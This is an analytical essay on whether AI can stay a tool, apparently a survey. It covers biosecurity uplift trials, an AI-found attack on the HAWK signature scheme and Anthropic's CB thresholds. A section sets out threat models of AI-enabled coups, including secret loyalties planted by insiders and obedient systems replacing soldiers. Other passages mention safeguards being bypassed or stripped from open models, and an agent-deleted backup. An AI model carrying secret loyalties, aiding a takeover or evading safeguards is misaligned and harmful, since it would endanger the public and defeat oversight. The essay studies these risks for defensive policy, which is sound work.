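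The participants received training only in safety and, before they were divided into groups, in how to use the models. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task, and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need. The models answered questions and people did all the physical work, so the study is evidence about AI as a tool in the strict sense.

The AI group did no better on the main measure, which was finishing the three core tasks. Four of its 77 members finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). But with so few successes, the experiment could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

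The smaller measures looked somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They fitted this model after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

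Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Nine novices, about one in 17, completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and more than half of the nine did so without AI. They had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to find elsewhere, but the result suggests that inexperience is a high but not absolute barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, similarly argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on attackers to lack them would be unwise.

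### Bad advice in 2025, better advice in 2026

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that bad advice was partly to blame for the disappointing result, so the obvious explanation, that hands-on skill can't be learned from text, was incomplete.

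They concentrated on a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which took no manual skill, only a careful reading of genetic sequences. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group had chosen correctly and 12 of them had then succeeded in the laboratory. That success rate of 21% suggested that people knew what to do but couldn't do it. But many of the 56 had ordered several items, including the right ones, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and a method that could work, and 12 successes among 29 people is a rate of 41%.

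The higher figure may slightly overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly were perhaps more careful in general. Still, much of the failure happened at a stage where a better model could have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial to find more benefit, which seems likely, but nobody has published a trial of that size with 2026 models.

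Computer-based tests show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores for experts working without AI on four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices seem to have held the models back.

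These results need several qualifications. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, far less than some novices had. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, in an order the researchers did not randomise. Two of the eight sets of tasks were agentic, so those results bear less directly on tools. And answering a question correctly does not show that someone could carry out the experiment. Even so, the contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that by 2025 AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier, while most of the practical barriers remained. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

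Automation could lower the practical barriers too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and intervened when machines failed, and its demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the laboratory, but the person making the request no longer has to be the one with the skill. This added risk comes from agents, so a rule limiting AI to giving advice would remove it.

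Developers run their own trials before releasing a model, but they don't all use the same baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used the company's new model, Beam, with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. The novices wrote plans and did no laboratory work, and the trial was too small for statistical significance. This kind of comparison measures how much a release adds to the help already available, but not how much help that was to begin with. A series of releases could each add very little while the total became dangerous.

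### Help for people who already have training

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist has fewer gaps to fill and is more likely to notice bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes beginners, who gain information but still lack practical skill, from scientists in neighbouring fields, whose knowledge gaps AI can fill. Specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. No published laboratory trial has measured what trained people could do with a current model, probably in part because such a trial would be expensive and alarming to run.

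The best available substitute is what developers publish about their own models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon capable of far more damage than any past catastrophe, including COVID-19.

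| Model | Released or assessed | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Hard to be confident about CB-1, but safeguards applied; below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1; below CB-2, with some uncertainty |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to use the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan they produced had at least one critical flaw, as did every plan the model wrote by itself in a scaffold, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans. The model was good at combining published research across fields, but it was poor at judging which plans would work and tended to make them too complicated. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5, saying that without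 safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 still could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

The trend continued in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results for teams of experts who spent 16 hours on a research scenario with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what score would have put it above. Anthropic concedes that its assessments rely more and more on subjective judgement, because the models now get nearly full marks on many of its objective tests.

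Some of these trials gave the models search and research functions, so those trials did not test a pure question-answering tool. But their main finding is about judgement, so it would also apply to a tool that only gives advice. If the models can't tell a workable plan from an impressive one, the user has to. That limits the danger from amateurs and leaves most of it with trained people who intend harm.

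Such people may exist. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development.

### An attack on a signature scheme

Cryptography consists entirely of calculation, so laboratory work is not an obstacle there. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard, and experts had been examining it for two years. One researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

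Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

This is the strongest evidence here for the premise that a machine can supply skill that hardly any person has, and many criminal groups could find $100,000. But a model that works on a problem for 60 hours is trying ideas, checking the results and deciding what to do next, which makes it much closer to an agent than to a program that answers one question. The model's final output was only a description of a weakness, which is what a tool would report. The case is therefore weak evidence that a pure tool could have found the attack, but stronger evidence of what somebody could do with such a tool if it existed.

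### Seizing power with fewer helpers

The examples so far involve people who want to destroy or steal. Another version of the argument concerns people who want to rule and may already hold high office or run an AI company.

Anyone who seizes a country normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines.

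They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that are loyal to one person and not to the law. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that would stay hidden while governments bought and used them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into an opponent's computers.

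Making AI obedient would make a coup easier in some ways. A system with goals of its own might be as dangerous to a would-be dictator as to everyone else, whereas a dictator could rely on one that did what its owner wanted. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and want military systems to follow the law. They also recommend searching models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems, so that no single group has a monopoly.

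A strict tool would be less useful to a dictator than this view suggests. If a system leaves every action to a person, somebody still has to guard the ministries and arrest the opposition, and those people can refuse. Replacing them takes highly autonomous agents, even if the agents have no goals beyond their orders. A superhuman adviser would still help, for example by working out which officers were likely to resist, and could perhaps reduce the number of helpers needed from thousands to hundreds. Keeping AI as a tool in Karnofsky's sense would therefore give real protection against a takeover in which AI replaces those helpers, but much less against one by a small group with exclusive access to the AI's advice.

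The proposed remedy is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a tool, because a system that refuses its owner's orders in order to prevent a coup is selecting its outputs for their effects. Bengio leaves the refusing to a separate guardrail instead, but the people most able to carry out a coup would often control the guardrail and could remove it.

This argument has no experimental evidence comparable to the laboratory trials. It relies on history and on a forecast that machines will be able to do most of the work of armies and governments, so it is hard to say how likely such a takeover is. The reasoning about why rulers need cooperation does seem sound.

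### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control of AI, accept that some will misuse it. They doubt that developers can do much to prevent this by changing the model, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email to a company's accountant looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster, and the harm comes later, from the false invoice or the malicious link. So they would put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers, banks and the companies that sell dangerous materials. They add that defenders can use AI too, and could be worse off if it were restricted.

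Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees with them about where to put the defences. Guardrails work moderately well for models that run on a company's own servers. But a sophisticated user can download an open model, whose internal numbers are public, and retrain it to answer anything. Rescorla puts the best Chinese models, which are open, roughly six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore do little more than delay misuse.

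Safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the two versions of that model in June. The public version sent questions on some topics to a weaker model, and the company admitted that this would sometimes happen to harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of blocked biology questions by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

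Whether downstream defences are enough depends on the kind of attack. They are well suited to stopping fraud, since banks can hold a suspicious payment without knowing who wrote the email that prompted it.

Software defenders have one large advantage, because they can search their own programs for flaws before anyone else sees them. Anthropic tries to increase this advantage by giving vetted defenders early access to its less restricted models. In the long run this might make software much safer, but Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. An attacker can use a flaw within hours of finding it, whereas a hospital may take months to install the repair, and better AI does little to shorten that delay. If open models catch up within a year, defenders have about that long to use their head start.

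HAWK is the most favorable case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the people who found its weakness wanted it fixed and it was still easy to fix. Fixing the same weakness in a method already built into banks, phones and passports would have taken years.

Biology is harder for defenders. Useful places to intervene include the companies that make DNA to order, which can check both the order and the customer. Mythos Preview did worse than two earlier models in Anthropic's test of evading such checks, a rare sign of progress for defenders. AI should also help to design vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer them. An infection that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month, so a defence that arrives after the release may save many lives and still come too late for millions of people.

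For that reason it makes sense to keep defences at the model as well, at least for the small number of topics where one failure could do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context is also weaker here than for email. A company that runs a model can look at everything a user has asked over several months, which is probably how it would notice a scientist working towards a weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a compromise in which everyone can use the version with strong biology safeguards and organisations doing medical research can apply for the other. This arrangement would not stop someone who had a comparable open model.

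Their reply is weakest against a seizure of power. The downstream defences against a coup are judges, journalists, officers and civil servants who refuse to cooperate, and obedient machines would replace these people. Having AI of their own would help them, but a group planning a coup would have strong reason to keep its best systems to itself.

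## Whether superhuman ability needs agency

A terrorist or would-be dictator could misuse an obedient superhuman tool only if someone can build one. Chess engines show that this is possible for a board game, and nobody in the debate denies it. The disagreement is over whether it is also possible for research, engineering and strategy, where problems take longer and the possible actions are not known in advance.

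Barak thinks agents get most of their intelligence from large static predictors. If he is right, systems trained on fixed data should overtake experts in one field after another, with reinforcement learning adding fairly little. Gwern expects the reverse, and argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the best tool will be no better than the best agent and "possibly much worse", because agents can get better results with less data and computation, and on harder problems.

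Individual systems can show where prediction alone has been enough for superhuman ability, but a superhuman system wouldn't refute either Gwern or Barak. If the system is a tool, Gwern could still be right, because an agent might do even better at the same task. If it is an agent, its predictor might be supplying most of the ability, which would fit Barak's view.

### Storms and proteins

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is one of the purest predictors in serious use. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 past storms (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). It predicts a slightly later state of the atmosphere from the current one, takes that prediction as its next input, and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Repeated runs give 1,000 possible futures for each storm. The model works in a loop, as a language model does in a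 scaffold, but it doesn't choose an action at any step.

Training adjusts the model only for accuracy. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) identifies the measure as the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole spread of forecasts with what happened:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the recorded value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E stands for the average. Lower scores are better. If a storm's winds reached 100 knots, a forecast of exactly 90 scores 10. A forecast split evenly between 90 and 110 scores 10 − 5 = 5, because it allowed for the uncertainty. On average, a forecast scores best by giving every outcome its true probability. Since y comes from an archive, no forecast made during training can change it.

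In DeepMind's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares the model's forecasts up to 6 September with the official ones from human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

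eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the official forecasters began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of their blended forecasts in 2026. So the model by itself beat experts who could look at its output. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected few real-world tasks to resemble chess in this respect, and predicting a hurricane's path is beginning to look like one of them.

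The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, who knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. A coastal city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours, and DeepMind's predicted path for Hurricane Lowell shifted much more than the official one before it settled. A program that blends several models and corrects their biases predicted storm strength better than DeepMind's model did. James Franklin, the retired official who compiled the figures, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, although the model's later performance supports the same conclusion. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The traditional physics-based models predicted it at least a day too late.

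Weather is an easy case in one respect, because acting on a forecast, for example by evacuating Florida, doesn't change the storm's path. Traffic is different because, as Gwern points out, Google Maps and Waze send so many drivers down the same roads that their advice changes the traffic. A predictor trained only on records from before people followed its advice would become less accurate as more people followed it. To stay accurate, it would have to account for its own influence, and a system rewarded for doing that well might learn to use that influence.

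Like the hurricane model, AlphaFold learned from past measurements, in its case laboratory measurements of protein shapes. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements. The version announced in 2024 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. People can't work out a protein's shape by eye, so "superhuman" here means better than experts using earlier software.

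Both systems were trained on measurements of nature. A barometer reading or a measured protein structure can be correct even if no expert could have predicted it, so a good enough predictor can outperform the experts. A language model trains mostly on text written by people. If it perfectly predicts how people would continue a text that begins with an unsolved problem, it will often produce a failed attempt. To do better, it needs another way to learn which answers are right, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs.

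### Hundreds of theorems, mostly from single prompts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model was given. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs, but 42% of the results come with complete versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

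The release looks like strong evidence that broad superhuman tools are possible. The problems came from most areas of mathematics, and specialists had failed to solve them. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program might in principle find by trying many cases. The rest were general arguments. In most cases a person asked once and got a paper, as they would with Karnofsky's tool.

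A model can still take many steps in response to a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI described giving a single prompt to a single AI agent, but quotes no claim from OpenAI that the agent worked in a single step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate that this is between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or word fragments. Even the low figure is about as much text as the Bible. A model that writes that much before answering has room to try an approach, find the gap in it and try another.

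It may also have learned to do this by being rewarded for success. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it trained the model, but two earlier systems were trained this way. Wei and Hsu, who worked on the OpenAI model that attempted the 2025 mathematics olympiad, told Scientific American that they used reinforcement learning and let the model think for hours. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google's account of its olympiad system, which also used reinforcement learning and explored several possible solutions at once before giving one answer.

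Reinforcement learning on problems like these makes the whole text of a successful attempt more likely, including both the final proof and the steps that led to it, such as testing a small case first or abandoning an approach that had stalled. After enough problems, the model takes such steps without being asked. A single prompt then triggers habits formed over a very large number of rewarded attempts. The same doubt applies to other tests in which a model answers hard questions one at a time, including a recent one in theoretical physics.

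Whether those habits amount to agency depends on the definition. Gwern counts even deciding how long to compute as an action. If agency means choosing outputs for their effects on the world, a model that picks its next line to bring a proof closer may have very little, since the line affects only the model's own working. Soares would worry that persistence learned from proving theorems carries over to other obstacles, including people. The mathematics release doesn't test this. It shows that a model can find superhuman answers when its owner gives it very little autonomy, but not that a model without goals could have found them.

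Outsiders can't investigate much further for now, because OpenAI has kept the model private and published prompts for only ten of the results, with summaries of the model's attempts.

### Agents working in teams

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how, a month earlier, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours.

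That comes to 880,000 agent-hours. The average result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the two kinds of hour are roughly comparable, the Navier–Stokes proof used several hundred thousand times as much computation. The October announcement links to the Navier–Stokes page when it mentions its model, so both projects probably used the same model. If so, comparing them can't show the effect of training. The projects differ in how much computation OpenAI used, how it organised the work, and how hard the problems were.

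The October release has a smaller example of the same thing. One of its most important papers, 199 pages long, proves that the zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to exclude. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours. Harder problems seem to need longer work, as Gwern would expect, but a pure predictor might also do better with more time.

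It is also unclear how much the Navier–Stokes agents did by themselves. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports on a dispute between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on a proof and questions how OpenAI arrived at one so fast. If people supplied the main idea, the agents only carried it through. Doing that so fast would still be superhuman, but it would be weaker evidence that discovery needs agents.

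Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem was a different kind of task, because mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote a complete, computer-checkable version in 11 days. They had to fill in every step that human readers take for granted and make thousands of pieces fit together. This is good evidence that agents can organise long work, though the mathematical insight came from the existing proof.

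Both team projects also give some support to Drexler's view that many bounded services could do the work of one general agent. Mathematicians can break a formal proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and one worker can prove a lemma without knowing the whole plan. In Lean, the next worker can rely on each lemma exactly as it is stated, so services don't have to pass each other a general impression of the subject, which Ngo objected they can't easily do. Few jobs outside mathematics and programming can be divided as neatly.

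A checker helps for a reason that has little to do with goals. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right nine times in ten. The chance that it gets a whole proof right in one go is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

or about one in 38,000. If ordinary software checks each step and asks for another try after every mistake, the model needs only about 111 tries at single steps to finish. All of that improvement comes from a loop that any programmer could write and read. Bengio wants a scaffold's decisions to be visible in the same way.

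Real proofs are harder than this, because a step can be correct and still lead nowhere. Something has to judge which lines of reasoning are worth pursuing, and reinforcement learning may teach that judgement much better than imitation does. So even when a loop can replace part of an agent, it may not replace the part that Gwern thinks matters most.

### Training, use and breadth

The cases are easier to compare when sorted by how developers trained each system, how people used it and how wide its task was.

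| Case | Training | Use | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane model | Prediction of past weather | Shows forecasts to people | Narrow: weather |
| AlphaFold | Prediction of measured structures | Shows structures to people | Narrow: molecules |
| AlphaGo | Imitation of human games, then reward for winning | Picks moves; could equally suggest them | Narrow: one game |
| 722 manuscripts | Unpublished; probably includes reward | Mostly one prompt to one agent, about three hours per result | Most of mathematics |
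| Navier–Stokes proof | Probably the same model | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | One problem, from a model with broad ability |
| Fermat proof | Imitation, then reward | Dozens of agents for 11 days | One known proof, from a model with broad ability |

The two systems trained only to predict are narrow, and the broad ones were all trained, or probably trained, with reward as well. There is no example of a broad system, trained only to predict, that does research better than the best experts. The closest is a language model before any reinforcement learning, which is broad and may well be better than any person at guessing the next word of a text, but its owners want it for something other than next-word prediction.

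The table somewhat oversimplifies breadth, because a system can become superhuman at a rare, difficult task by learning a wider one. Google, for example, forecasts hurricanes with the same model it uses for everyday weather, according to Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's work on cyclones. If this also worked for predicting scientific experiments, a predictor might become useful across much of science without ever being rewarded for a result, but nobody has shown that it does.

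The lack of an example could mean that broad superhuman ability needs reward, as Gwern would say, or only that companies haven't tried very hard to achieve it without reward. Reinforcement learning works and customers pay for the result, so a company has little reason to spend a frontier training budget on testing an alternative.

### An experiment that could decide it

A proper test would separate the effects of how a system learned from the effects of how people use it. Researchers would train two systems with the same total computation, one only to predict a fixed dataset and the other partly by reward. They would then run both systems on the same tasks, once with a short answer and once with a long search, again giving both the same computation each time.

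Suppose the predictor solved 5% of the problems when it answered briefly and 30% when it searched at length, while the reward-trained system solved 15% and 35%. Search would account for most of the ability, and society would lose rather little under a law that allowed only predictors. If the reward-trained system solved 10% and 60% instead, Gwern would be right about the tasks that matter most. The test would need to include some tasks without an automatic checker, such as planning an engineering project, because mathematics may overstate the ability of both systems.

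It would be difficult to keep text by reward-trained models out of the predictor's training data, because the web now contains a great deal of it, including OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. A predictor that learned from such text would pick up some of what those models learned from reward, which would spoil the experiment. But people could also use this effect deliberately. They could let agents make discoveries in a closed setting and then train a tool on the record, in which case agency might be needed to gain an ability but not to keep it.

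*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) makes part of this comparison with small language models, testing them on mathematics and programming problems before and after reinforcement learning. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original predictors solved more of the problems when given many attempts, often hundreds. This suggests that reward mostly made good answers more likely and did not create the ability to find them, which favours Barak's view. However, the models were far weaker than today's, and a predictor that succeeds once in several hundred tries is useful only if something can pick out the successful answer.

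Nobody appears to have published the full comparison for models near the current frontier. OpenAI could do some of it cheaply with the more than 3,600 problems its model failed to solve in October. It could randomly assign half of them to single agents and half to teams, and give both halves the same amount of computation. That would show whether teamwork adds anything beyond extra computing time, but not whether reward was needed.

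The cost of running the tests should become less of an obstacle in a few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, a set of tests that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $1,000 in five years. Training the two systems would still be expensive. LawZero's Predictor, which is supposed to learn without being rewarded for the consequences of its outputs, could eventually serve as one of them, but LawZero would have to train it at a large enough scale for a fair comparison to be informative.

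## How much autonomy people are handing over

An AI system's owner decides how much it may do without asking. Gwern predicts, on commercial grounds, that owners will keep giving up their approvals because waiting for a person slows the work down. We can now partly test this prediction against records of actual use. These records are easy to misread because some owners may never let an agent work alone for hours even though it could, while others may allow an agent to do more than it can handle.

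### How long programmers let an agent run

The most detailed records of what people let AI agents do come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long the agent's turns lasted. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that new users may have lowered the figure, since the number of users doubled by mid-February, or that people had returned from their holidays to smaller, more tightly defined tasks.

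A typical session has about four turns. If the very long turns are spread evenly, roughly one session in 250 contains one, so the increase comes from a small group of ambitious users. The increase was also smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this to mean that the models' ability was not the main limit, and that users were gradually trusting the agent more and giving it bigger jobs. That is plausible, although people may need weeks to learn what a new model can do, which would also smooth out a jump.

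At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. At about ten actions per turn, though, a 9% rate means roughly one interruption per 110 actions, and logs don't record whether anyone was watching the rest.

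The comparison uses newer and older accounts, so it may exaggerate how much people change. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start.

Since then, auto mode, which replaces most approvals with a guardrail, has become the usual default. The February figures counted people who had deliberately removed the approvals. A new user's agent now has much of the same freedom without the user changing any settings, so a higher figure today would be weaker evidence of trust.

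Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit because Claude classified the actions, and checks showed that it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none.

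People were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds, but supervision was lightest on the kind of work for which a superhuman system would be most useful.

Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, for example an email to a customer. A small share of actions can still affect many jobs. If each of 40 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in the whole job would be

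1 − 0.992^40 ≈ 0.27

In practice such actions probably cluster in certain products, like customer service agents, and are almost absent elsewhere.

### Who makes the decisions

An agent can run for a long time and still leave the important choices to its user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) therefore examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each to the user or to Claude.

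Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16.

People who knew more about a task handed over more of it. An expert's prompt typically set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts gave more precise instructions and knew what to ask the agent to verify, so it could do more before it needed them again. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that human work will shift towards specifying tasks and checking results, at least while the human is still the one who understands the problem.

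However, counting decisions doesn't measure how much each one matters. In the cloud-bill example, the command that deleted the auditors' backups might well count as one execution decision among dozens, though it mattered more than all the others.

The study also leaves out every session without a person at the keyboard, such as a job that a company's software starts each night. Anthropic says this unattended use is "a substantial share of activity" and that measuring it is a priority. These are also the sessions in which people have handed over the most control. The February figures on turn length have the same gap, so both studies probably overstate how much control people keep in general.

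In the sessions it did cover, the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and running programs, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a running service may reach customers before a reviewer can catch it.

### What agents can do without help

The best-known measure of unaided ability appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is roughly

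p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at nearly five hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The leading models have in effect reached the limit of what these tasks can reliably measure, and stronger models are now on sale.

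The scale was already unreliable at its upper end. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The upper bound for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. A later note by METR (2026) found that one possible correction might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even the largest of these errors is small compared with the growth in horizons from minutes to many hours over a few years.

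An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people five hours. The agent is usually several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't how long an owner can leave it alone. Succeeding half the time also isn't good enough for most unsupervised work. If h is five hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour and a quarter, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take them about three minutes. The three-minute figure is extrapolated from the curve, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. It may still explain why the owner of a very able agent keeps checking its work.

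The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance jobs that clients paid for. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, and graders at the Center for AI Safety compare each result with a professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The projects include design, architecture and data analysis as well as software. Scale AI, which helped create the index, says a typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200.

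When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a gain due partly to better scaffolds. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that this result alone shows the model can do important work that was impossible before.

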